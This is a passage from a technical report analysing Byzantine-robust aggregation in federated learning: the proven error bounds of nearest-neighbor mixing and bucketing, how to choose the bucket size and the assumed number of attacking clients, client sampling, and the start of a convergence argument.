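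### Why the coefficient falls

Let $S$ be the set of honest clients and $\bar x_S$ the average of their updates. The argument works for any set of $n-f$ clients, as the definition of $\kappa$ requires.

Take any point $\mu$, and let $y_\mu$ be the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it. Allouah and colleagues first show that $y_\mu$ is close to the honest average if the honest updates are close to $\mu$:

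$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2 .$$

To see why, write $M_\mu$ for the set of nearest updates. Both $M_\mu$ and $S$ contain $n-f$ of the $n$ clients, so at most $f$ members of $M_\mu$ lie outside $S$, and equally many members of $S$ lie outside $M_\mu$. The shared members cancel:

$$y_\mu-\bar x_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\left(\sum_{i\in M_\mu\setminus S}(x_i-\mu)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus M_\mu}(x_i-\mu)\right).$$

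Subtracting $\mu$ from every term doesn't change the difference between the two sums, because they have equally many terms. Together they have at most $2f$ terms, and the squared length of a sum of $2f$ vectors is at most $2f$ times the sum of their squared lengths.

The last step is to bound those squared lengths. The honest updates that the average left out belong to $S$, so their squared distances from $\mu$ add up to at most the total over $S$. The same bound holds for the attackers' vectors that the average included, because $M_\mu$ has the smallest total squared distance from $\mu$ of any $n-f$ updates. Adding the two bounds and multiplying by $2f/(n-f)^2$ gives the inequality.

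The next step applies this to each honest client, with its own update $x_i$ as the point $\mu$, and averages the results. The right-hand side then contains the mean squared distance over all pairs of honest updates, which is twice their variance. So

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the variance $V$ of the mixed honest updates around their own average $\bar y_S$, plus the squared bias $b^2$, where $b=\|\bar y_S-\bar x_S\|$ is the distance mixing has moved the honest average. In the example with 25 clients, the mixed honest updates are ten zeros and ten values of 0.5. Their average has moved from 0 to 0.25, so $V$ and $b^2$ are both 0.0625. The sum is 0.125, down from an original variance of 1.

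A bound on the variance alone is not enough, because a step that replaced every update with the same arbitrary vector would reduce the variance to zero, and the base aggregator would return that vector. The base aggregator can only find the average of the vectors it receives, so the proof also has to limit how far mixing moves that average.

The last step combines the two. A base aggregator $F$ with coefficient $\kappa$ returns a point within $\sqrt{\kappa V}$ of $\bar y_S$, and $\bar y_S$ lies at distance $b$ from the true average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

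$$\|F(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\left(\sqrt{\kappa}\sqrt{V}+b\right)^2\le(\kappa+1)(V+b^2).$$

Inserting the bound on $V+b^2$ gives the coefficient of the whole procedure:

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

If $\kappa$ stays bounded as the fraction of attackers $f/n$ falls, as it does for Krum and the medians, then $\kappa'$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, which is the best order any rule can achieve.

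### Why no round is an exception

The inequality holds for every possible list of updates, and its proof involves no randomness, so the attackers can't wait for a round in which the server makes an unlucky random draw.

Bucketing splits the updates at random into groups of size $s$ and passes on the group averages. Allouah and colleagues show that for any way of shuffling the clients, there are updates whose variance bucketing does not reduce. If the members of each group hold identical vectors, the group averages have the same variance as the original updates. This can happen without any attackers. Bucketing reduces the variance on average over the shuffles, but some rounds get no reduction, and Allouah and colleagues describe these as the attackers' best opportunity to do damage.

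They also measured the difference while training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. At every step, they divided the error of the aggregate by the spread of the honest updates. With two attackers among 17 clients, using either ALIE or inner-product manipulation, this ratio was consistently lower and fluctuated less with NNM than with bucketing.

However, the guarantee for each round limits the error only to a multiple of the variance among the honest updates in that round. The permitted error is therefore larger when small batches make those updates noisy.

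### When the proven coefficient improves

Mixing replaces a coefficient $\kappa$ with a bound of $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, which may be larger than $\kappa$. It is smaller only if

$$8f(\kappa+1)<(n-f)\,\kappa .$$

Dividing by $n$ and collecting the terms with $\delta=f/n$ gives $\delta(8+9\kappa)<\kappa$, or

$$\delta<\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa}.$$

Wang and colleagues state this condition and attribute it to the textbook *Robust Machine Learning* by Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot (2024). They conclude that NNM helps when the attackers make up a small fraction of the clients.

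The right-hand side depends on the rule but is below 1/9 for every $\kappa$, so the theorem proves no improvement for any base aggregator once attackers make up a ninth of the clients. When the fraction is smaller, the theorem proves an improvement only for rules whose coefficient $\kappa$ exceeds $8f/(n-9f)$. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, this threshold is 0.73.

The values below are calculations from the published formulas for that case. The limit for any rule is 0.056.

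| Base aggregator | Proven $\kappa$ alone | Proven $\kappa$ with NNM | Multiple of the limit with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.33 | 3.09 | 56 |
| Geometric median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 41 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 41 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 10 |
| Huber-type clipping | 0.12 | 0.47 | 8 |

Mixing about halves the bounds for Krum and the medians. It worsens the bounds for the trimmed mean and for Huber-type clipping, because these rules already have coefficients of the right order.

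Each rule's $\kappa$ depends on $\delta$, so one can solve for the share of attackers at which mixing stops improving the bound. This share is 9.8% for Krum and 9.4% for the medians. For the trimmed mean, mixing makes the proven coefficient worse with any number of attackers. When attackers are very rare, the coefficient rises from about $6\delta$ to about $8\delta$.

Mixing helps most when there are few attackers. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, it reduces Krum's proven coefficient from 6.01 to 0.056, a factor of 107. No rule can get below 0.001 in this case, so the coefficient is still 56 times the limit. The gap remains as attackers get rarer. For small $\delta$, the coefficient with mixing is about $8\delta(\kappa+1)$ and the limit is about $\delta$, so their ratio tends to $8\times7=56$ for Krum and $8\times5=40$ for the medians. Allouah and colleagues call the result optimal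 in the sense that it has the best possible order, but the constant can still be large.

Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't show that the procedure has improved. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, the true coefficient of Krum alone lies somewhere between 0.98 and 6.33. With mixing, the theorem guarantees only that the coefficient is below 3.09. These ranges overlap, so Krum's worst case could be better without mixing.

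The bounds prove that mixing helps only if the bound with mixing is below the lower bound without it, which is close to 1 for Krum and both medians. By the same formulas, this requires attackers to make up less than about 1.7% of the clients for Krum and 2.3% for the medians. Among 100 clients, that means at most one attacker with Krum and two with the medians. Above these shares, the guarantee is also weaker than the earlier baseline of using one randomly chosen honest client's update.

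### Bounds that worsen while accuracy improves

In the MNIST comparison of Allouah and colleagues, mixing made the measured accuracy much better, even though it made every proven coefficient worse. Attackers were 4 of the 17 clients, or 24%, which is far above a ninth and makes the factor $8f/(n-f)$ equal to 2.46. The table lists the calculated bounds beside the lowest accuracy that each rule reached across the five attacks.

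| Base aggregator | Proven $\kappa$ alone | Proven $\kappa$ with NNM | Worst accuracy alone | Worst accuracy with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.67 | 23.8 | 10.19% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 8.35 | 23.0 | 57.86% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.35 | 23.0 | 19.48% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.85 | 11.9 | 27.45% | 79.04% |

The theorem therefore can't explain these gains. Allouah and colleagues used 17 clients in all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, with between 2 and 8 attackers. Even 2 out of 17 is 11.8%, so all of these experiments lie in the range where the theorem proves no improvement for any rule.

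Part of the gap comes from the proof's treatment of the honest updates that an average leaves out. It allows for the case in which these few updates account for all of the squared distance from $\mu$. Suppose instead that all honest updates lie at the same distance from each other. The $f$ updates left out then account for only a small part of the total, and each attacker's vector that replaces one lies no farther away. Repeating the calculation for this case replaces the factor $8f/(n-f)$ with

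$$\frac{8f^2}{(n-f)(n-f-1)} .$$

For 4 attackers among 17 clients, the factor falls from 2.46 to 0.82, so mixing does bring the honest updates closer to their true average. For 5 attackers among 100 clients, it falls from 0.42 to 0.02. Real updates from clients with different data aren't equally far apart, so this only roughly indicates why NNM might do better in training than the theorem suggests.

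Mixing didn't improve every result in the experiment, either. Under ALIE, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.01% to 81.26%. It still raised the geometric median's worst result, because accuracy rose from 57.86% to 86.33% under sign flipping and from 65.61% to 75.27% under inner-product manipulation. An operator who expected only ALIE would have done better without mixing, but few operators can know which attack to expect.

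### An input on which mixing does harm

A better proof could not close the whole gap to the limit. The following example is calculated from the definitions and is not a published result.

Suppose that of 100 clients, 90 honest ones send 0, five honest ones with rare data send 1, and five attackers send a value slightly above $-1$. The honest average is $5/95$, or about 0.053. The attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the clients with rare data are.

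Without mixing, Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean return 0, so neither the rare clients nor the attackers affect the result. With mixing, each client in the majority averages its 95 nearest updates, which are the 90 zeros and the attackers' five updates, so its mixed update is about $-0.053$. The attackers' mixed updates have the same value. Since 95 of the 100 mixed updates are identical, any base aggregator with a finite coefficient must return that value. Mixing therefore moves the aggregate away from the rare clients, doubling its distance from the right answer and quadrupling its squared error.

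For general $n$ and $f$, dividing this squared error by the variance of the honest updates gives

$$\kappa'\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f}.$$

This is four times the lower bound for any rule, and it holds for every base aggregator. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, the true coefficient with NNM is therefore at least 0.22, and with Krum as the base aggregator it lies between 0.22 and 3.09.

Mixing hurts the rare clients in this example because the majority's averages have room for only five outside updates, and the attackers can take all five places by sending vectors slightly closer to the majority than the rare clients' vectors. Mixing works well when each honest client's neighbors represent the whole population, but a small group far from everyone else can lose its influence to attackers on the opposite side.

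When fewer than a quarter of the clients are attackers, putting NNM before Huber-type clipping is certain to make the worst case worse. The proven coefficient for clipping without NNM, $2f/(n-3f)$, is then smaller than $4f/(n-2f)$.

### A tighter step from decentralized learning

Work on networks without a central server has since led to a better constant. In such networks, clients often use gossip, in which each client repeatedly moves its vector toward those of its neighbors until all the vectors roughly agree. An attacker can disrupt this as easily as a plain average. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) protect each move by applying a robust rule to the differences between a client's vector and its neighbors'.

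In 2026, Gaucher and colleagues showed that NNM is one step of this robust gossip, which the server simulates as if every client could talk to every other. Client $i$ moves from $x_i$ to

$$y_i=x_i-G\big(x_i-x_1,\dots,x_i-x_n\big),$$

where $G$ stands for a robust version of the sum of the differences, with weight $1/(n-f)$ on each. If $G$ keeps the $n-f$ shortest differences and drops the rest, $y_i$ is the average of the $n-f$ nearest updates, as in NNM.

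This view separates the design of $G$ from the rest of the proof. Gaucher and colleagues measure the quality of $G$ by a number $\rho$. For any differences $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients, the error of $G$ must satisfy

$$\left\|G(z_1,\dots,z_n)-\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}z_j\right\|^2\le\frac{\rho f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|z_j\|^2 .$$

With $z_j=x_i-x_j$, this is the inequality from the start of the NNM proof, with $\rho$ in place of 4. The remaining steps are the same and give

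$$\kappa'\le\alpha(\kappa+1),\qquad \alpha=\frac{2\rho f}{n-f}.$$

Gaucher and colleagues call $\alpha$ the mixing contraction factor. They write it as $\delta$, but this report uses $\delta$ for the share of attackers. The factor is an upper bound on the variance plus squared bias after mixing, as a fraction of the original variance. NNM has $\rho=4$, so $\alpha=8f/(n-f)$. Their own rule, CS+, clips long differences instead of dropping them. It has $\rho=2$, which halves the factor to $\alpha=4f/(n-f)$.

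Their analysis of Huber-type clipping shows how clipping avoids this factor of two. As before, the clipping radius $\tau$ is the $2f$-th largest length, so the $f$ attackers can add an error of at most $f\tau$ before division by $n-f$. At least $f$ of the $2f$ longest differences belong to honest clients, and clipping shortens each honest one by its length minus $\tau$. When the two errors are added, the subtracted $\tau$'s cancel the attackers' $f\tau$, leaving at most the total length of $2f$ honest differences. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound with $\rho=2$. In NNM, by contrast, the error includes both the honest differences that the server drops and the attackers' differences that replace them.

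In the example with five rare clients, clipping at this length moves all 100 updates to approximately 0. The rare clients and the attackers pull the majority equally hard in opposite directions, so they cancel out. The squared error is then the same as without mixing, and a quarter of the error with NNM.

The smaller factor changes which rules benefit. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, $\alpha$ falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and the formula gives these proven coefficients:

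| Base aggregator | Alone | With NNM | With CS+ mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.33 | 3.09 | 1.54 |
| Geometric and coordinate-wise medians | 4.46 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Huber-type clipping | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The trimmed mean now improves as well. By the same algebra as before, mixing improves a rule's bound when $\delta<\kappa/(4+5\kappa)$, so the highest share of attackers at which any rule can gain rises from a ninth to a fifth, still below the 24% in the MNIST comparison. For small $\delta$, the bound falls from 56 to 28 times the limit for Krum and from 40 to 20 times for the medians.

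Gaucher and colleagues' 2024 experiments with CS+ used only networks without a server. CS+ did better than NNA, especially against a new attack that exploits the network's structure. A server that simulates a fully connected network has no such structure to exploit, so CS+ may not have this advantage there.

A server could also mix several times before aggregating. Each pass replaces $\kappa$ with $\alpha(\kappa+1)$. For Krum with NNM and 5 attackers among 100 clients, the proven coefficient falls from 6.33 to 3.09, then 1.72, then 1.15, and approaches $\alpha/(1-\alpha)=0.73$. The limit isn't zero because each pass can add bias even as it brings the updates closer together. In gossip, Gaucher and colleagues likewise find that the variance shrinks with every step while the bias accumulates, and that the total error can eventually rise.

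With CS+, the same calculation gives 0.27, less than half the previous value but still more than twice the 0.12 of Huber-type clipping without mixing. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that even the best coefficient obtainable from their mixing result is worse than that of Huber-type clipping.

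## Setting the bucket size and the assumed number of attackers

Before training starts, the operator has to choose the group size $s$ for bucketing and the assumed number of attackers $\hat f$ for NNM. The theorems for NNM assume that the true number $f$ is known, but no operator knows it. A bad choice of $s$ or $\hat f$ can give a worse result than skipping the pre-aggregation step.

### How many groups the attackers reach

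Bucketing turns the $n$ updates into $\lceil n/s\rceil$ group averages, and one attacker can set its group's average to any value. The base aggregator's robustness therefore depends on the effective corrupted fraction, which is the share of groups with at least one attacker. Each attacker is in only one group, so at most $f$ groups are contaminated, and the effective corrupted fraction is at most about $s\delta$.

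Take 20 clients, four of them attackers, and groups of two. The probability that the four attackers land in four different pairs is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}\,2^4}{\binom{20}{4}}=\frac{3360}{4845}\approx 0.69 .$$

When 20 updates, four of them from attackers, are paired at random, the attackers usually contaminate four of the 10 pairs, which doubles the corrupted fraction from 20% to 40%. In 30% of draws, two attackers share a pair and only three pairs are contaminated. In about 1%, the attackers fill two pairs. The expected number of contaminated pairs is 3.68. Resampling is an earlier form of bucketing in which the server copies each update $s$ times and averages the copies in $n$ random groups of size $s$. It has the same 40% maximum, because two copies of each attacker's update can reach 8 of 20 groups.

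When there are few clients, the contaminated share of groups can reach one half even with small groups. Karimireddy and colleagues ran most of their attack experiments with 25 clients, five of them attackers. Groups of two give 13 groups, of which up to five, or 38%, are contaminated. Groups of three give only nine groups, so the contaminated groups are a majority if each attacker lands in a different one. This happens in 36% of rounds, and no base aggregator can give a guarantee in those rounds.

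Krum loses its guarantee even earlier. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the classical guarantee requires $n\ge 2f+3$ inputs, which is 11 when $f=4$. Twenty clients with four attackers easily meet this condition, but ten pairs with four contaminated fall one short. The 13 groups in the larger system just meet it.

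When $s$ doesn't divide $n$, the last group is smaller than the others. The pseudocode of Karimireddy and colleagues divides every group's sum by $s$. With $s=2$, this would halve the update of a client left alone in the last group. Their proof divides by the group's actual size, and an implementation should do the same.

### The group size with the smallest bound

Larger groups also make the inputs more alike, since the expected squared distance between two clean group averages is at most $\rho^2/s$. The earlier bound for the geometric median shows how the two effects trade off. With bucketing, $s\delta$ replaces $\delta$ and the spread shrinks by a factor of $s$:

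$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le\frac4s\left(\frac{1-s\delta}{1-2s\delta}\right)^2\rho^2 .$$

This follows from the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues, although the final constant they print is too small. They write the effective corrupted fraction as $1/2-\nu$, and their last line has $1/\nu$ where the calculation gives $1/\nu^2$. The table lists the factor in front of $\rho^2$, where $s=1$ means no bucketing.

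| Attackers | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3$ | $s=4$ | Best $s$ | Largest $s$ with $s\delta<1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.08 | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.09 | 0.35 ($s=22$) | 53.1 ($s=49$) |
| 5% | 4.46 | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.78 ($s=4$) | 13.4 ($s=9$) |
| 10% | 5.06 | 3.56 | 4.08 | 9.00 | 3.56 ($s=2$) | 9.00 ($s=4$) |
| 20% | 7.11 | 18.0 | none | none | 7.11 ($s=1$) | 18.0 ($s=2$) |

The last column matters because Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem sets $s=\lfloor\delta_{\max}/\delta\rfloor$, so that bucketing uses all of the corrupted fraction $\delta_{\max}$ that the base aggregator can tolerate. For the geometric median, $\delta_{\max}$ may be anything below one half. In every row, an operator who sets it close to one half gets a worse bound than without bucketing. The theorem still holds because its constant grows without limit as $\delta_{\max}$ approaches one half, but describing the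 error as order $\delta\rho^2$ hides that growth.

Let $x=s\delta$ be the effective corrupted fraction. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives $2x^2-5x+1=0$, whose relevant solution is $x=(5-\sqrt{17})/4\approx0.22$. The best group size $s$ is therefore about $0.22/\delta$, which makes the bound about $35\,\delta\rho^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues have their own bound for Krum, which holds only while fewer than a quarter of the inputs are contaminated. The same calculation for that bound gives $x=1/8$ and about $85\,\delta\rho^2$, so the best groups for Krum are little more than half as large.

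Buckets of two improve the geometric median's bound only if fewer than 14.6% of the clients are attackers, and Krum's only if fewer than 8.3% are. When attackers make up between a quarter and a half of the clients, buckets of two can leave half or more of the inputs contaminated. The only option left is $s=1$, which just shuffles the clients, so bucketing doesn't help. NNM's theorem still gives a finite coefficient in this range, but it is no better than the base aggregator's own.

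### How far the tests support groups of two

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend mild bucketing with $s=2$. The bound for the geometric median supports this choice when there are about 10% attackers. With 1% attackers, larger buckets are better, because buckets of 22 reduce the factor in the bound to 0.35, while buckets of 2 can never reduce it below 2.

With 20% attackers, pairing raises the bound from 7.11 to 18, but in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments it improved accuracy for almost every combination of rule and attack across five attacks. In the mimic experiment, with five attackers among 25 clients, pairing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.93% to 91.17%. A likely reason for the difference is that the bound allows a contaminated group to contain anything, while these attackers send vectors close to the honest ones or, in the mimic attack, a real honest update.

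They tested different group sizes with 53 clients, using centered clipping as the base aggregator and inner-product manipulation as the attack. With five attackers, larger groups made training converge faster, but $s=2$ was good enough. Groups of two also continued to work as the share of attackers approached 25%. The theory allows no more than that, since 13 attackers can contaminate 13 of the 27 groups and a 14th would give them a majority.

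But this test was easy because the attackers sent the honest mean multiplied by $-0.1$. A plain average of all updates would still point in the right direction, and would be only 10% shorter with five attackers and 27% shorter with 13. Centered clipping with a wide radius behaves much like a plain average, so we can learn little from these runs about the best $s$ for Krum or the medians. Without better tests, an operator could start with pairs and use larger groups only when attackers are very likely to stay well below 10%.

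### Assuming too few attackers

NNM fails completely if $\hat f$ is even one too small. Suppose the operator assumes four attackers among 17 clients and there are five. The server then replaces each update with the average of the 13 updates nearest to it, including itself. Only 12 clients are honest, so every average includes at least one attacker. If the five attackers all send the same vector at a large distance $M$ from the honest updates, the honest clients' mixed vectors move by about $M/13$ and the attackers' mixed vectors end up about $5M/13$ away. The attackers can make $M$ as large as they like, so they can push all 17 vectors that reach the base aggregator arbitrarily far from the honest average.

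The coordinate-wise median alone would have tolerated five attackers among 17 clients, and it doesn't need an estimate of $f$. Applying NNM first makes the whole procedure depend on $\hat f$.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove a general version of this failure in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. For every $\hat f$, some rule is robust to $\hat f$ attackers but has no finite coefficient against any larger number. Training with such a rule can diverge from any starting point, even on well-behaved losses. Their example is the trimmed mean, which can leave $f-\hat f$ of the attackers' values in the average.

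Bucketing tolerates errors in $f$ better, because $f$ is used only to choose $s$ and any setting of the base aggregator. For example, an operator with 100 clients might expect ten attackers and use pairs with the geometric median. If there are actually 15, the factor in the bound rises from 3.56 to 6.13. The guarantee fails only at 25 attackers, when half of the 50 groups can be contaminated. With groups of four, it already fails at 13. Small systems have less room for error. With 20 clients in pairs, five attackers contaminate half of the groups in 52% of rounds.

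A trimmed mean applied after bucketing still has to drop up to $f$ values at each end, but from a shorter list. If the software takes a trimming fraction instead of a count, the fraction therefore needs to be about $s\delta$, not $\delta$.

### Assuming too many

Overestimating costs accuracy in every round, including rounds without an attack. Chen and colleagues show that a rule built for $\hat f$ attackers has

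$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when the true number $f$ is at most $\hat f$. The proof reuses the example behind the limit $f/(n-2f)$, except that the rule now has to ignore $\hat f$ honest clients, because all of them might be attackers.

With 5 attackers among 100 clients, the limit rises from 0.056 to 0.12 for $\hat f=10$ and to 0.27 for $\hat f=20$. With no attackers, it is still 0.25 for $\hat f=20$, so the limit depends mainly on how many attackers the operator assumes.

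With NNM, a larger $\hat f$ can remove the influence of honest clients with rare data. Suppose that all 100 clients are honest, 90 send 0 and ten with rare data send 1, so the right answer is 0.1. With $\hat f=5$, each client in the majority averages 90 zeros and five ones, and the median of the mixed vectors is 0.053. With $\hat f=10$, the majority's averages contain only zeros, so the median is 0.

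The proven coefficients get worse in the same way. A rule proven robust to $\hat f$ attackers keeps its coefficient when there are fewer. For NNM with Krum and 100 clients, the coefficient is 3.09 for $\hat f=5$ and 6.89 for $\hat f=10$, and the latter is slightly worse than Krum alone. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for NNM that uses both $\hat f$ and the actual number of attackers $f$, $\kappa'\le\frac{12\hat f(\kappa+1)}{n-f}$. With $f=5$, this bound is smaller than the one based on $\hat f$ alone only from $\hat f=28$ on.

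They measured both kinds of error by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The server used the trimmed mean without mixing, and the attackers sent random noise. The table shows accuracy for their most heterogeneous split (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and for a nearly uniform one (parameter 10).

| Assumed attackers | None present, very heterogeneous | None present, nearly uniform | Four present, very heterogeneous | Four present, nearly uniform |
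|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 80.24% | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 51.87% | 78.28% | 11.46% | 25.70% |
| 4 | 48.47% | 77.93% | 54.58% | 75.80% |
| 5 | 47.25% | 77.67% | 49.83% | 75.77% |
| 7 | 43.38% | 77.87% | 43.69% | 74.02% |

When four attackers are present, assuming three lowers accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, even though the attack isn't coordinated. If the noise values are larger in magnitude than the honest ones, all four fall on the same side of the honest values in only one of every eight vector entries. In the other seven, dropping the three highest and three lowest values removes everything the attackers sent. Contamination in an eighth of the entries was apparently enough to ruin the model.

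Overestimating the number of attackers does much more harm when clients hold dissimilar data. With $\hat f=7$, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values of 16, which makes it the coordinate-wise median. Without attackers, this loses 2 points on the nearly uniform split and 22 on the heterogeneous one.

On the heterogeneous split with $\hat f=4$, the model did better with four attackers than with none. This may be because the noise takes up about half of the eight trimmed places in each entry, so the server throws away fewer honest values.

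These figures give a rough estimate of when protection is worthwhile. On the heterogeneous split, assuming four attackers lowers accuracy by 17 points compared with plain averaging if there are none, and raises it by 45 points if there are four. If these are the only two possibilities, protection raises expected accuracy when the chance of an attack is above 28%. On the nearly uniform split, the threshold is only about 3%. An operator who cares more about avoiding a useless model than about average accuracy would use protection even at a lower chance of attack.

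Wang and colleagues also find that overestimating the number of attackers raises the coefficients of the two rules they study, while underestimating it can make training diverge. They suggest that the operator can set $\hat f$ to the largest number of attackers the rule can resist. The results above for heterogeneous data are evidence against this. It seems better to use the largest number of attackers plausible for the system, with a small margin if the server runs NNM.

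### When the server samples clients

Large systems contact only some of their clients in each round, so the number of attackers in the sample varies by chance. If 10% of a large population are attackers and the server samples 20 clients, it gets two attackers on average, but five or more in 4.3% of rounds. An operator who set $\hat f=4$, twice the expected number, would therefore give the attackers control over NNM's output in about 22 of every 500 rounds.

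Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a rule for choosing $\hat f$ so that this almost never happens. Let $\hat n$ be the number of sampled clients, $T$ the number of rounds, and $p$ the desired probability that no round has more than $\hat f$ attackers. The operator takes the smallest whole number $\hat f$ between $\delta\hat n$ and $\hat n/2$ that satisfies

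$$D\!\left(\frac{\hat f}{\hat n},\,\delta\right)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\hat n}\ln\frac{T}{1-p},$$

where $D(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far a share $a$ is from the expected share $b$. The rule works because the probability of sampling $\hat f$ or more attackers in one round is at most $e^{-\hat n D}$. The condition keeps this below $(1-p)/T$, so over $T$ rounds the total risk stays below $1-p$.

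If the sample is too small, no $\hat f$ below one half satisfies the rule. Allouah and colleagues show that one always exists once

$$\hat n\ \ge\ \left\lceil \frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{D(1/2,\delta)}\right\rceil+2 .$$

With 10% attackers and $p=0.99$, this comes to 26 clients for 500 rounds and 29 for 1,500.

They used these sample sizes to train models with NNM and the trimmed mean on 150 clients, of which 15 were attackers. They report $\hat f=11$ and $\hat f=13$ as the solutions to the rule, but recomputing them gives 12 and 14.

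The discrepancy is harmless because the rule is very cautious. The probability that a sample of 26 from these 150 clients contains ten or more attackers, calculated exactly, is 0.0000078, so the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is at most 0.4%. Setting $\hat f=9$ would therefore have been enough. The choice affects accuracy because the best possible coefficient is $9/8$ for a rule built for nine attackers when nine are present, but 6 for a rule built for 12 when 12 are present.

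The table compares the published rule with the exact binomial probabilities for a large population with 10% attackers, 500 rounds and a 1% risk. The last column gives Chen and colleagues' limit for the exact value of $\hat f$, in a round with the expected number of attackers.

| Sampled clients | Expected attackers | $\hat f$ from the rule | $\hat f$ from exact probabilities | Lowest possible $\kappa$ |
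|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | none | 9 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 12 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 24 | 0.36 |

If every client were present and $\hat f$ were exactly right, the limit would be 0.125. A server that samples 20 clients can therefore protect itself against unlucky rounds only by assuming that nearly half of the sample are attackers. This assumption makes aggregation worse in all the ordinary rounds.

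Sampling restricts bucketing even further. Buckets of two require $\hat f$ to be below a quarter of the sample. Only the sample of 100 meets this requirement, and in the worst case 24 of its 50 buckets are contaminated.

Allouah and colleagues also give a larger sample size that guarantees $\hat f/\hat n$ stays within a constant factor of $\delta$, so sampling more clients does not improve the order of the error. For 20% attackers and 500 rounds, this size is 186 clients, which is modest for a population of 1,000. For 10% attackers it is 369, more than the 150 clients in their own experiments, so the server would have to contact all 150.

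In a separate test with 30 attackers among 150 clients, they set $\hat f$ to half of the sample and found that training failed with fewer than 30 sampled clients. They see this as confirmation of their theory, but the theory leaves a wide range between the sample size below which it predicts failure, about 3, and the size it gives as sufficient, 57.

### Surviving a round with an attacker majority

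Attackers are much more likely to form a majority when the sample is small. If 20 clients are sampled from a population with 10% attackers, attackers make up half or more of the sample in about seven rounds per million. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) tested a much harsher case, with 25 clients, five of them attackers, and a 10% chance that each client takes part in a round. A typical round then has two or three clients. Attackers outnumber honest clients in 7.4% of rounds, and no choice of $s$ or $\hat f$ helps in those rounds.

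One defense is to limit how far a single round can move the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) does this by clipping the differences between successive gradients. Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs large batches or occasional full gradients, which are inefficient in deep learning. In their tests, a momentum version avoided the early collapse of the simpler methods, but it was less accurate than their own method and sometimes failed badly on heterogeneous data.

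Their method, DeMoA, has the server store the latest momentum of every client. In each round it updates the vectors of the sampled clients, shrinks the others slightly, and aggregates all $n$ of them:

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha q)\,m_i+\begin{cases}\alpha\, g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ was sampled,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a client takes part, $g_i$ is its new gradient and $\alpha$ sets the weight of new gradients. Since the base aggregator always receives one vector per client, the corrupted fraction is $\delta$ in every round. The operator can then choose $s$ and $\hat f$ as if everyone took part, without the margin for rounds that happen to sample too many attackers.

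The server must store one model-sized vector per client, which takes a lot of storage with millions of clients, and many of the vectors are out of date. In the tests with centered clipping, DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it did poorly with some other base aggregators. Its guarantee also covers far fewer attackers than the tests included. With 10% participation and Otsuka and colleagues' example aggregator constant of $c=10$, their theorem allows less than 0.19% attackers even in the simplest case, while their experiments had 20%.

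## Carrying the guarantee from one round to a trained model

A small coefficient $\kappa$ limits the aggregation error in one round. Training repeats that round hundreds or thousands of times, and the attackers can push in the same direction every time. The convergence theorems show that the damage is still bounded. Training stalls roughly where the true gradient is as small as the typical aggregation error.

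### Adding up the errors

Suppose that every honest client computes its exact gradient. Let $g_t$ be the average honest gradient in round $t$, and let $L$ be the smoothness constant, which means that this gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. With a learning rate of $1/L$, smoothness gives

$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_t)\le \mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t-1})-\frac{1}{2L}\|g_t\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|R_t-g_t\|^2 .$$

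The loss therefore falls whenever the aggregation error $R_t-g_t$ is shorter than the true gradient. The squared error is at most $\kappa\zeta^2$, because $\zeta^2$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients. Adding up $T$ rounds cancels all the losses except the first and the last. If $F_0$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, then

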